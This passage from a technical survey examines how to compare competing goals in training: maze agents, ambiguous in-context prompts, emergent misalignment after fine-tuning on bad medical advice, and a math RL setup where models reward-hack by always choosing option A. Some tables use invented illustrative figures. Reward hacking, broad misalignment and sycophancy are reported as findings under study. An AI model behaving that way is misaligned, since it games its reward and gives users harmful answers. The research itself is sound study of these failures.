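2. The object's value is *v* = *f* · *Sw*. The *saliency matrix* *S* sets how quickly training on each feature changes behaviour, and how far training on one feature carries over to others.
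3. If the object is alone in the maze, the simulated agent reaches it with probability e^v / (1 + e^v). With two objects, the probability of reaching object A first is e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. The simulation adjusts *w* in small steps to make the agent reach its training object more often. A setting τ (tau) stops the probability from going all the way to 1.
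5. The researchers compare the predictions with the real agents' choices and adjust *S*, τ and the starting value of *w* to reduce the error.

The fit uses 57 adjustable numbers for 298 agents, including 190 whose training runs the main analysis left out. Its estimates for the strength of the features used as training goals are:

| Feature | Estimated strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
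| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

The diamond is weaker than red and blue, which fits the behaviour of the agent that trained on a red diamond.

The predictions have an average error of 0.15 (measured as KL divergence, where 0 is perfect), compared with 0.37 for random guessing and 0.09 for fitting a separate score to every object for every agent. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the method picks the preferred object in 79% of pairs. When fitted only to single-stage agents, it still predicts two-stage agents much better than random guessing.

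### Choosing the test objects

The fitted numbers also show how the choice of test objects can change the apparent preference. If the simulated training runs until it settles, the value of a test object B after training on object A is

value of B = start of B + (1/τ − start of A) × overlap(A, B) / overlap(A, A)

"Start" is an object's value before training. The overlap adds up the entries of *SS*ᵀ for every pairing of a feature of A with a feature of B. For a red diamond and a blue diamond, these entries are −0.48 (red and blue), 0.35 (red and diamond), 0.25 (diamond and blue) and 3.50 (diamond and diamond), for a total of about 3.63. The red diamond's overlap with itself is 8.72. With starting values of −1.76 and −1.57 and 1/τ = 1.43, the blue diamond's value is

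−1.57 + (1.43 + 1.76) × 3.63 / 8.72 ≈ −0.24

The same calculation gives −0.04 for a red cross, 0.30 for a black diamond and 0.49 for a red plus. If the agent reaches one of two objects, the difference in value predicts which:

| Same colour, new shape | Same shape, new colour | Predicted share that goes by colour |
|---|---|---|
| Red plus | Blue diamond | 67% |
| Red cross | Blue diamond | 55% |
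| Red plus | Black diamond | 55% |
| Red cross | Black diamond | 42% |

All four pairs seem to test whether this agent prefers red objects or diamonds, but the predictions range from a clear lean towards colour to a lean towards shape. These predictions come from the fitted numbers, not from observed choices, but the same thing could happen in a real test. An experiment with only one pair of objects could give either answer, so each goal needs several test objects.

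### Salience and matching compared

The main advantage of Brown and Young's method is that it uses every agent and every pair, without requiring any two features to be equal. It also predicts results in untested cases. However, testing 298 agents on 276 pairs, with 100 episodes per pair, takes more than 8 million episodes. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit goals whose parts interact. The fit would have to be redone for another architecture.

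Salience also can't replace a separate measure of difficulty, because it is estimated from the preferences that the experiment is trying to explain. Black may have a low salience estimate because the network learns black slowly or because black objects look like walls, and the estimate doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Estimated salience is still useful for choosing candidate features. Red and diamond, with estimates of 4.5 and 3.5, are a more promising pair for comparing colour with shape than black and cross, at 1.6 and 8.9. The experimenter would then train fresh agents on each feature alone and compare how quickly they learn.

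Two goals that are equally difficult for a fresh agent may not be equally difficult for one that has already trained on something else. Brown and Young found that values from the first training stage persisted through the second. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more, and the cross shape much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. So the experimenter should measure difficulty on copies of the agent that will enter ambiguous training, without resetting what it learned earlier.

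### Proxy return as a test of competence

A low score on the intended goal may only reflect a capability failure, as happened when Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of an agent's game images. To rule this out, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also report the *proxy return*, each policy's score on the proxy reward.

The check needs three averages, which they take over batches of 256 levels. Together they separate the main possibilities:

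| Intended return, ambiguous levels | Intended return, distinguishing levels | Proxy return, distinguishing levels | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | The agent pursues the intended goal |
| High | Low | High | The agent competently pursues the proxy |
| High | Low | Low | The agent lost its competence, or pursues some other goal |
| Low | Low | Low | The agent never learned the task |

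Their agents with standard training matched the second row when distinguishing levels were rare. Another of their experiments shows why the first column is necessary. They trained agents with an adversary that selects the levels where the agent scores lowest. In the maze with cheese in the corner, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the selected levels for most training mixtures. The agents scored poorly on both distinguishing and ambiguous levels. Someone who looked only at the distinguishing levels might have mistaken this failure to learn for a wrong goal.

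A high proxy return needs a baseline too, because an agent can earn it by accident. In the corner maze, an agent can earn both rewards by passing through the corner on its way to the cheese. The proxy return of an agent trained only on distinguishing levels provides a baseline, much as the invisible object does in the redesigned maze. In the cheese-and-dish maze, reaching either object ends the episode, so an agent can earn both rewards only when the objects share a square.

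An agent with middling scores on both goals may be pursuing one goal in some levels and the other elsewhere, a pattern that an average over levels would hide. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals. They explore the idea that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues.

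Varying one feature of a level at a time can reveal where an agent fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents on 122 levels with the same walls and starting square, moving only the cheese. Mapping the results by cheese position showed that some agents had blind spots, where they failed although they did well elsewhere.

### A checklist for agents

| Check | What it can catch | Study |
|---|---|---|
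| View the shrunken image one colour channel at a time | An object that is missing from the channel the agent relies on | Ramanauskas and Şimşek |
| Compute the path to each object with the other blocked, and compare lengths and step costs | A goal that is unreachable or costs more effort | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
| Measure accidental pickups with an invisible object in the same mazes | A full preference that looks partial, or an agent that avoids the rival object | Ramanauskas and Şimşek |
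| Count the episodes in which the agent reaches neither object | A preference score that rests on few real choices | Brown and Young |
| Test each goal with several different objects | A preference that depends on one pair of objects | Brown and Young |
| Measure difficulty on copies with the same training history | A match that earlier training has upset | Brown and Young |
| Report the intended return on both kinds of level, and the proxy return on distinguishing ones | Incompetence that looks like a wrong goal | Abdel Sadek and colleagues |
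| Break the results down by features of the level | An agent that switches between goals | Dorn and colleagues |

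## Comparing goals in language models that cannot be built to order

An experimenter can adjust the difficulty of a visual goal by recolouring a gem or enlarging a bird in a picture. Goals like "be accurate" and "please the rater" are harder to adjust. If a company trains an assistant on ratings from people who usually reward correct answers, both goals fit the ratings, and the company has no similar way to make one of them slightly easier.

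The difficulty of these goals is also hard to measure. Computing a codelength requires labels, so someone would have to judge whether each answer is accurate and, separately, whether a rater would like it. Those judgements contain errors that distort the codelength. Accuracy is also easier to judge in arithmetic than in tax law, so a codelength measured in one subject may not hold in another.

Researchers have instead put ambiguous examples in a model's prompt, trained models towards two different solutions and compared them, and scored generalization against what a model can do after direct training.

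### Ambiguous examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 prompts of 16 examples that fitted two different rules. In one prompt, the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could depend on the sentiment or the subject. The model then labelled reviews for which the two rules give different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

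For each rule *h*, they calculated

h-accuracy = share of test examples on which the model's label matches the label under rule h

The test contains only examples on which the two rules disagree, so the two accuracies add up to 100%, and 50% means no lean either way. Each score covers 1,200 test examples and averages over three random sets of prompt examples. They tested a base model, davinci, and text-davinci-002, which had further training to follow instructions:

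| Task and data | Standard rule | Rival rules | davinci follows the standard rule | text-davinci-002 follows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (IMDb and Yelp reviews) | Positive or negative | Source, length, final punctuation, a particular word, words in capitals | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Toxicity (CivilComments) | Toxic or not | Group mentioned, length, words in capitals | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| Inference (MultiNLI) | Whether one sentence follows from another | Genre, length, negation, shared words | 31.9% | 66.1% |
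| Question answering (BoolQ) | Yes or no | Question word, question form, passage length, shared words | 38.2% | 73.4% |

Both models relied on sentiment, but on the two tasks with pairs of texts, the base model leaned towards the rival rules while the instruction-tuned model leaned towards the standard ones. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed the second model to similar tasks. The models' pretraining data also differed.

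They did not check that the models could use each feature alone. The nearest thing is a set of prompts in which half of the examples fit only one rule. In these prompts the other rule is right exactly half the time, so it says nothing about the label, as in a single-goal control. These are the shares of test reviews on which text-davinci-002 went by the rival rule instead of sentiment:

| Rival rule | Ambiguous examples | Half the examples fit only the rival | Label words that name the rival |
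|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant review | 7.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 43.8% | 12.8% |
| Length | 1.4% | 23.9% | 72.3% |
| Final punctuation | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

The first row is the most informative because the model could tell film reviews from restaurant reviews, so inability to distinguish them does not explain why it chose sentiment in the ambiguous prompts. The last row is unclear because the model may be unable to detect the punctuation mark or may have a strong bias toward sentiment. The length results show that a control can also understate ability. The model rarely classified by length after eight disambiguating examples with the labels 1 and 0, but it usually did when the labels were "short" and "long".

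Toxicity has the opposite problem, because a model that can't recognize toxicity from 16 examples would score about the same as one with no preference, near 50%. Si and colleagues read scores near 50% as a sign that the models may have no strong bias there. But even when half of the examples fitted only the toxicity rule, davinci followed it just 51.1% of the time.

A full single-goal control would also include test cases on which the rules agree, to help show whether a model fails because it cannot follow a rule or because the rival rule interferes.

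Si and colleagues say that extractability does not extend easily to learning from a prompt. One possible extension is to use the online code with the language model in place of the probe. The experimenter shows the labelled examples one at a time and adds up the bits needed to encode each label given the earlier examples. If the 16 sentiment labels take 6 bits and the punctuation labels take 15, the relative codelength is 15/6 = 2.5. Because 16 labels are few, this ratio should be an average over many prompts.

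### A narrow and a broad way to give bad advice

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. A model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one subject often starts giving harmful answers in others, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Bad medical advice is equally consistent with the policies "give bad advice on medical questions" and "give bad advice on everything". In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025), a chat model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

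To compare the two policies, the researchers needed a model that had learned only the narrow one. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not produce such a model. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data. Broad misalignment disappeared only when that share fell to about a twelfth, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

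They succeeded by adding a penalty:

total loss = loss on the bad medical advice + k × KL(original model, fine-tuned model) on other subjects

The KL term measures how far the fine-tuned model's answers on other subjects have moved from the original model's. With a large enough *k*, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller *k*, some models also gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained weights. Those models had learned the broad policy in a suppressed form, so the researchers left them out of the comparison.

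The researchers trained narrow and broad versions of three kinds of change to one layer: a steering vector (a fixed list of numbers added to the activations) and two sizes of LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights). They compared the versions in three ways:

- *Loss at a given size.* They multiplied the trained weights by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical data. The narrow solutions typically needed larger weights to reach their lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the broad solutions'.
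- *Stability under noise.* They replaced the trained weights *x* with √(1 − ε²) *x* + ε*y*, where *y* is noise perpendicular to *x*, and raised ε. The narrow solutions got worse faster in all three set-ups.
- *Stability under further training.* They removed the penalty from a narrow model and kept training on the medical data. The model became broadly misaligned.

### Whether the comparison measures difficulty or bias

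The gap in loss partly follows from the method. The broad run minimizes M, the loss on medical advice, while the narrow run minimizes M + kK, where K is the change on other subjects and kK is the penalty for it. If both runs find the best solution available to them, the broad run can't end with a higher M than the narrow run, whatever policy it learns. The return to the broad policy then adds only a little evidence, because removing the penalty makes a lower loss available and training moves towards it.

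The need for larger weights and the sensitivity to noise don't follow from the method in this way. They show that the narrow policy is harder than the broad one for this model to carry out. Since ease is arguably part of inductive bias, they also help explain why fine-tuning produces the broad policy. But they don't show what the model would do if the two policies were equally easy. The results with diluted data also suggest that the narrow policy is harder, because it did badly even when the training data supported it, much like a goal that fails its single-goal control.

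A matched test would need two narrow policies whose conditions are equally hard to learn. For example, an experimenter could train a model on bad advice about medical bills, which are both a medical and a financial topic, and see whether the bad advice spreads to other medical questions or to other financial ones.

It isn't obvious why a broad policy should fit medical data better. When a reader asked, one of the researchers replied that the narrow policy needs an imperfect "is this medical?" check, and that the training loss punishes each miss heavily. Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the broad model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.5, which costs 1 bit. The narrow model gives 0.6 to 95% of the answers (0.74 bits) and 0.001 to the 5% that its check misses (about 10 bits):

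0.95 × 0.74 + 0.05 × 10 ≈ 1.2 bits

The narrow model does better on 95% of the answers but has the higher loss. The reader objected that models are very good at recognizing medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The objection is fair, and measuring how often the check misses would help settle it.

Small weights are probably not the whole explanation either. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice and compared the rate of unsafe answers in the training subject with the rate in others. They converted each rate to a point on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1, and the points fell close to a straight line:

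point for another subject ≈ α + β × point for the training subject

The slope β shows how fast the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. Comparing slopes avoids mistaking a model that has learned little for one that has learned narrowly. If the model learned the broad policy mainly because that policy needs smaller weights, a stronger penalty on large weights should make the behaviour spread more at the same rate of unsafe medical answers. Across the range of penalties that Mukherjee and colleagues tried on one of the models, the slopes differed by at most 0.13. Changing the size of the LoRA adapter had a similarly small effect.

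Choosing which layers to train made a larger difference. Training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63 from medical to do-it-yourself advice, and training only the last three gave 0.37. Suppose that 50% of medical answers and 16% of do-it-yourself answers are unsafe. If more training raises the medical figure to 84%, the do-it-yourself figure rises to about 36% with the first slope and 26% with the second. For sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), the choice of layers made little difference.

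The broad policy may be easy to learn because the model already has something like it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a set of directions in a model's activations that existed before fine-tuning. Removing them throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. But removing the pre-existing directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour, so this method can't be used to make the two policies equally easy to learn. The result comes from a single model.

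Loss and noise comparisons require both solutions to exist already. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measured something before fine-tuning that goes with how far a behaviour will spread. They taught models behaviours such as mentioning goblins or flattering users, always under one system prompt, and tested them under others:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

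They also measured the distance between the model's activations under the training prompt and under its default prompt. Across 15 prompts and four behaviours, larger distances correlated with narrower learning (0.72 for one model and 0.59 for another).

Zhao and colleagues could also change the distance, which makes it the closest thing here to a control for difficulty. They trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would under the default one, which reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then taught it sycophancy under the playful prompt, narrowness was 5.6 points instead of 26.0. The control is imprecise, though, because matching two other prompts to each other left the distance at 0.0211 but still lowered the narrowness of sycophancy to 16.9 and raised that of reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) from 18.5 to 26.0.

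### Scoring generalization against direct training

To separate a wrong goal from a capability failure, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, divide a model's accuracy on a new task by what it achieves after training on that task itself:

elicitation = accuracy after training on another task / accuracy after training on this task

One study trained reward models, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better, and tested them on 69 pairs of training and test tasks. A version of LLaMA-30B trained on Python problems was 84% accurate on US history questions. Its elicitation, the ratio of this accuracy to that of a model trained directly on the history questions, was 87%, which implies that direct training reached about 97%.

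The same kind of model did much worse on tests that separated following instructions from related behaviour. For example, it preferred responses that disobeyed an instruction when the prompt offered $100 for disobeying. Direct training reached almost 100% accuracy on most of the test tasks, so few of the failures happened because the model couldn't learn the task. Accuracy after training on another task had almost no correlation with accuracy after direct training (below 0.07), but it had a correlation of 0.7 with the accuracy of an untrained baseline. This baseline picks the response more predictable to the language model. Clymer and colleagues suggest that features common in pretraining text may be more salient to the model, but they call their evidence for this weak.

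The baseline also matters because a model can score well without having learned anything from the training task. Their second measure subtracts it:

differential elicitation = (accuracy after training on another task − accuracy of the baseline) / accuracy after training on this task

On the 15 hardest pairs, a model that matched direct training would score 48%. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning scored 4%, and the best of seven methods scored 12%.

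Elicitation needs care when the task is hard. There are two responses to choose from, so a guesser is right half the time. If direct training reaches 97%, the guesser's elicitation is 0.5 / 0.97 ≈ 52%, but if direct training reaches only 60%, it is 83%. Subtracting chance from both figures avoids this:

(0.84 − 0.5) / (0.97 − 0.5) ≈ 72%

Clymer and colleagues list other weaknesses of direct training. It can teach a new skill instead of revealing an old one, so they used at most 650 examples. The model can also learn to exploit cues in the test task, so for some tasks they trained on a cleaned version. And high accuracy after direct training doesn't show that the model has a general concept of following instructions.

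Elicitation covers only the intended goal, which is the larger gap when comparing goals. The experimenter would also have to train a second copy of the model on labels that follow the proxy, and compare both the learning curves and the final scores.

### What each approach holds equal

| Approach | Holds equal | Leaves free | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous prompts | How well each rule fits the examples | How easily the model recognizes each feature | This model goes by this rule after these examples |
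| Comparing learned solutions | The model, the harmful data and the kind of weights trained | The difficulty of each policy, which is what it measures | One policy is cheaper for this model to carry out |
| Scoring against direct training | Ability on the new task, measured as accuracy | How fast the model learns the task, and everything about the proxy | A failure is not simply inability |

The company with the assistant could use all three methods to compare accuracy with pleasing the rater. Training the model directly on each goal would show whether it can learn both, and the learning curves would show how much the goals differ in difficulty. If the difference is large, results from ambiguous prompts or fine-tuning will only predict how this assistant behaves.

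### An ambiguous reward for mathematics

Reinforcement learning on language models raises the same problem. The GPT-2 experiments with measured codelengths dealt with it by using features that are easy to label. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used a more natural goal in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and rewarded models for choosing the right answer, which was always option A, so solving the problem and choosing A earned the same reward. They tested the models with the right answer in random positions.

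For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with the answers shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, then scored about 67% and chose A 33% of the time. After ambiguous training, it scored about 26% and chose A 99% of the time. Larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems.

The shuffled runs work as a single-goal control for mathematics. There is also evidence that some models could still do the mathematics after ambiguous training. According to a language model judge, Qwen2.5-3B reached the right answer in its written reasoning but selected a wrong option on about 66% of test questions. A stricter check that compared only the final numbers found this on 19% of questions.

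But Mishra and colleagues did not match the difficulty of the two goals. "Choose A" doesn't require reading the question, so the small models may have learned it only because it was much easier. The larger models may have resisted because they are less prone to shortcuts, or because mathematics is easier for them.

As a control, the researchers could have shuffled the answers, rewarded A whether or not it was right, and counted the training steps until the model reliably chose A. They could then have compared this count with the steps needed to learn from the shuffled mathematics questions. Because many of the models could already solve some of the problems, the researchers would also have needed to measure each model's accuracy on both goals before training, using a prompt that explicitly states the goal.

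The researchers could also have made the shortcut harder, since its difficulty can be adjusted even though that of the mathematics cannot. For example, the right answer could be A or B when the first number in the question is even and C or D when it is odd, with a second property of the question deciding between the two letters. The experimenter could add more properties until a model trained on the rule alone learns it about as quickly as it learns the mathematics. Repeating the ambiguous training with shortcuts of increasing difficulty, starting from "always A", would show how hard the shortcut has to be before Qwen2.5-1.5B goes back to solving the problems.

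## Checking that the match survives training, new seeds and larger models

Suppose the search finds a rule about the numbers in the question that Qwen2.5-1.5B takes as long to learn as the mathematics. That match applies to one model before ambiguous training begins. During training, learning one goal changes how fast the model learns the other, and the activations that a probe reads also change. A new seed can lead a run to learn the other goal, and the same two goals may not be equally difficult for a larger model.

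### Competition between two features

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen drew objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They used linear probes to read these properties from two untrained standard image networks. Colour was the easiest to read, then shape, then texture. They then trained the networks on images in which two properties always went together, so either one predicted the label perfectly.

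After training, colour was much easier to read than shape in one network, and shape was much easier to read than texture in the other, the same order as before training. Sometimes the harder property became even harder to read than in the untrained network, although it predicted every label. Because both pairs were unequal from the start, the experiment shows that training can widen a gap, but not what happens to a closely matched pair.

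The likely cause is the same one that slowed learning on the Boolean data. Once a network has learned one feature, it makes few errors, which leaves little gradient for learning the other. Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues called this *gradient starvation* in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In one experiment, they brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats, and trained a network to tell them apart. Tests on the unaltered photographs showed that the network had relied on brightness alone.

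A slight change in the data can cause this. In *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020), a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a small shift left a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, another optimizer and several standard kinds of regularization did not bring the curved boundary back.

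They define one feature as starving another if making it stronger lowers the trained model's response to the other. They prove that this happens in a simplified case, where a very wide network learns two features of unequal strength from overlapping examples. If all features are exactly equal in strength, the equations for them separate, which is a theoretical argument for matching. But real matches are never exact and real networks have finite width, so an experimenter still has to find out how much a small remaining gap matters.

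### How seeds decide a close race

If a network learns both features suddenly, as it does parities, then in almost every run it may rely on whichever it learns first. The effect of a small gap in difficulty therefore depends on how much the learning times vary between runs.

Suppose a network takes 66 epochs on average to learn the spurious feature alone and 70 to learn the target. If both times follow bell curves with the same standard deviation and vary independently,

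share of runs that learn the spurious feature first = Φ(gap / (√2 × standard deviation))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a gap of 4 epochs:

| Standard deviation of each learning time | Runs that learn the spurious feature first |
|---|---|
| 20 epochs | 56% |
| 5 epochs | 71% |
| 1 epoch | More than 99% |

The same 6% gap hardly matters in the top row but determines the outcome of almost every run in the bottom row, so features that a network learns at very predictable times need a closer match.

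The calculation assumes that the network learns each feature as fast as it would learn that feature alone, until one of them dominates. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), a theoretical study of a two-bit parity, gives a reason to doubt this. The parity and the spurious feature affect each other's learning in nonlinear ways that do not arise when a network learns the parity alone, and the spurious feature eventually suppresses the parity. The time a network takes to learn each feature alone is therefore only a first approximation of how it learns them together.

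An average over runs hides this kind of competition, so the experimenter should look at the runs one by one. These are two invented sets of ten runs, each tested on 200 disambiguating cases:

| Share of cases in which each run follows the target (%) | Average | Split index |
|---|---|---|
| 46, 52, 55, 49, 44, 51, 53, 48, 54, 48 | 50% | 0.005 |
| 2, 97, 99, 4, 95, 3, 98, 5, 96, 1 | 50% | 0.88 |

The split index, with shares written as fractions, is

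split index = variance of the shares / (average × (1 − average))

The index is 0 if every run has the same share and 1 if every run follows a single goal. With 200 test cases, chance alone produces an index of about 1/200 = 0.005, so the runs in the top row do not differ detectably. In the bottom row, no run behaves like the average. A change in relative difficulty would mostly change how many runs follow each goal, so the experimenter should report that number and treat each run as one observation, however many test cases it has.

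The difficulty measurement needs several seeds too, especially for the harder goal. Hermann and Lampinen compared the internal representations of networks trained on the same task in different runs. The average similarity was 0.41 for texture, the hardest property, and 0.62 for shape. So a probe on a single run probably measures the difficulty of a hard goal less reliably than that of an easy one.

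There is also a way to test whether competition produced a preference. Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which they call *spectral decoupling*. It keeps the network from becoming very confident on the basis of one feature, so errors remain from which it can learn the other. They tried it on coloured digits whose colour usually predicted the label in training and usually predicted the wrong label in the test:

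| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7% |
| With the output penalty | 68.4% |
| Ordinary, on grey digits | 73.0% |

The penalized network had still learned colour, but its colour-based predictions were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh colour. All the methods in this comparison used the test images to tune their settings, so the 68.4% is optimistic.

An experimenter could repeat the ambiguous training with this penalty. If a strong preference for one goal shrinks, competition was probably magnifying a small gap between the goals. If the preference persists, the result is less informative, because *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon) shows that shortcuts can dominate a linear network even under a strong output penalty. The penalty also changes the learner, so this experiment can help explain the original model's preference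 but cannot replace testing that model.

### How difficulty changes during training

Qiu and colleagues followed individual neurons while their networks learned a target and a spurious feature from strings of bits. The neurons separated into two groups, one that put its largest weights on the spurious positions and mostly kept them there, and one that gradually came to focus on the target positions. In image tasks, where neurons are harder to classify, the team retrained the last layer once for each feature and found that very few neurons had large weights in both retrained layers.

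When the features were parities, the network learned the spurious one in an early burst and the target later, but with staircases it learned both at once. So an experimenter can't assume that a network finishes learning the easier feature before it starts on the harder one. Some methods for removing shortcuts depend on that assumption, and they failed on the staircases.

The network also kept the spurious feature after learning the target, if the two agreed often enough. At λ = 0.9, a retrained last layer could still recover the spurious feature late in training. At about 0.6, the feature faded as the network learned the target. Their formula for the loss makes this plausible. Before the network has learned the target, the best weight for the spurious feature is ln(λ / (1 − λ)). Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that this weight falls by about half once the network is confident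 in the target, from 2.2 to 1.1 at λ = 0.9 and from 0.41 to 0.20 at λ = 0.6. At λ = 1 there is no best weight, because a larger one always lowers the loss, so ambiguous training never pushes the network to drop a spurious feature it has learned.

The learning rate can also affect whether the match survives training. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, networks trained with small learning rates kept their spurious subnetworks and memorized the examples that contradicted them. Large rates turned confident mistakes on those examples into large updates that disrupted the subnetworks. Fully ambiguous data contains no such examples, so a large learning rate won't reliably remove the spurious feature.

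Since the representations change, the experimenter should save checkpoints and measure difficulty again at each one. Here is what the company might find after matching capitals and safety faults on its untrained classifier (the figures are invented):

| Training step | Capitals, bits | Faults, bits | Relative codelength | Follows the faults goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 300 | 1.00 | 50% |
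| 50 | 260 | 290 | 0.90 | 49% |
| 100 | 200 | 280 | 0.71 | 35% |
| 400 | 90 | 360 | 0.25 | 6% |

By step 50 capitals were already easier to extract, while the classifier still chose evenly, so the match at step 0 had failed by the time the preference appeared. The last row doesn't measure difficulty in the same sense, because faults became harder to read as a result of the classifier settling on capitals, much as the property the model didn't favor did in Hermann and Lampinen's images. If the company adjusted the capitals until the codelengths at step 400 were equal, it would be adjusting the outcome of the experiment.

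Even the change by step 50 might be the start of the choice between the two features. The two single-goal controls avoid this problem because the features don't compete in them. At each measured step, the company can compare the codelength of capitals in the run trained on capitals with the codelength of faults in the run trained on faults. If the two curves stay close, a gap that opens in the ambiguous run comes from competition. If they separate, the company has to match the features again, using the whole curve instead of its starting point.

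Measuring difficulty at one early checkpoint can also mislead. Lim, Kim and Moon trained a network from random weights on Waterbirds images with the birds made 40% smaller. At first it called every bird a landbird, the more common label. During that phase it learned the background more slowly than the true label, and their measure of ease ranked the background as harder throughout. Yet the finished network's answers agreed more with the background than with the true label.

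*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that in image networks, early layers contribute to shortcuts mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and late layers mostly by losing the target feature. A probe on an early layer might miss the loss of the target feature, so it is safer to probe at least one early and one late layer at each checkpoint.

### Measures that mix difficulty with evidence

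Lim, Kim and Moon call their measure of ease *availability*. It starts from a table K with an entry for every pair of training examples, which records how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on the other. For a list g of labels, each +1 or −1,

availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² × ‖K‖)

where ‖g‖ and ‖K‖ are the sizes of the list and the table. Availability is high if learning one example tends to push the others towards their correct labels, so the network learns such labels quickly. They computed it on 500 randomly chosen training examples, and this is the measure that rose with the shortcut's correlation with the true label.

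Availability describes the network on that dataset reasonably well. It is a poor basis for matching, because how often the features agree is part of the evidence, and a measure of difficulty should not move with it. A simplified case shows the damage. Suppose that K is the sum of a part that follows the spurious feature, with weight 4, and a part that follows the target, with weight 1. Then the formula gives:

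| How often the features agree | Availability of the spurious feature | Availability of the target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.24 | 4.0 |
| 75% | 0.98 | 0.46 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The network is the same in every row, and the spurious feature is four times as easy for it. But when the features nearly always agree, a training step that helps with the spurious labels also helps with most of the target labels, so the target looks almost as easy. An experimenter who measured difficulty on data with 95% agreement might accept this pair as matched.

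*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* makes a related criticism of Pezeshki and colleagues, whose "strength" of a feature combines how well it predicts the label with how easily a network can use it. The remedy is to measure difficulty on the balanced grid already needed for the probes, where the features are independent, and to repeat the measurement at every later checkpoint. The two goals can still agree perfectly on the ambiguous training set, because the data then supports both equally.

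### A new match for each model size

A match also depends on the network's starting weights. Lim, Kim and Moon trained an image network to tell dogs from cats in photographs where the animal's colour usually predicted its species. When the network started from random weights, colour had the higher availability and the network depended on it. When the same architecture was first pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dogs and cats, the animal had the higher availability and the network depended more on it.

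Network depth also changes the balance between features. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues trained fully connected networks of several widths and depths on the same data, with a spurious feature that was 64 times as strong as the target but less predictive (0.85 against 0.9). The shortcut bias, averaged over 10 runs, increased with depth. This suggests that deeper networks respond more to a given difference in strength, so a match made on a shallow network is likely to fail on a deep one. They didn't test this directly, because they deliberately made the two features unequal and did not match any pair.

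Suppose the company matches capitals and safety faults on a small classifier and then tests three sizes on the same messages. In these invented figures, the classifiers follow the logistic curve used earlier, with a slope of 1.8 and a preference of 60% for the faults goal at equal difficulty:

| Classifier | Capitals, bits | Faults, bits | Relative codelength | Follows the faults goal, small model's match | Follows the faults goal, fresh match |
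|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 400 | 400 | 1.00 | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 240 | 320 | 0.75 | 47% | 60% |
| Large | 150 | 300 | 0.50 | 30% | 60% |

The classifiers' preference at equal difficulty is constant across sizes, but using the small model's match makes larger classifiers appear to favour the proxy more. This happens because both goals get easier with size, but capitals get easier faster. Reusing this match can also hide a real trend. If the large classifier had scored 60% on the same messages, the results would look flat, although on this curve its preference at equal difficulty would be about 84%. Cruz and colleagues' results for a larger GPT-2 carry this risk.

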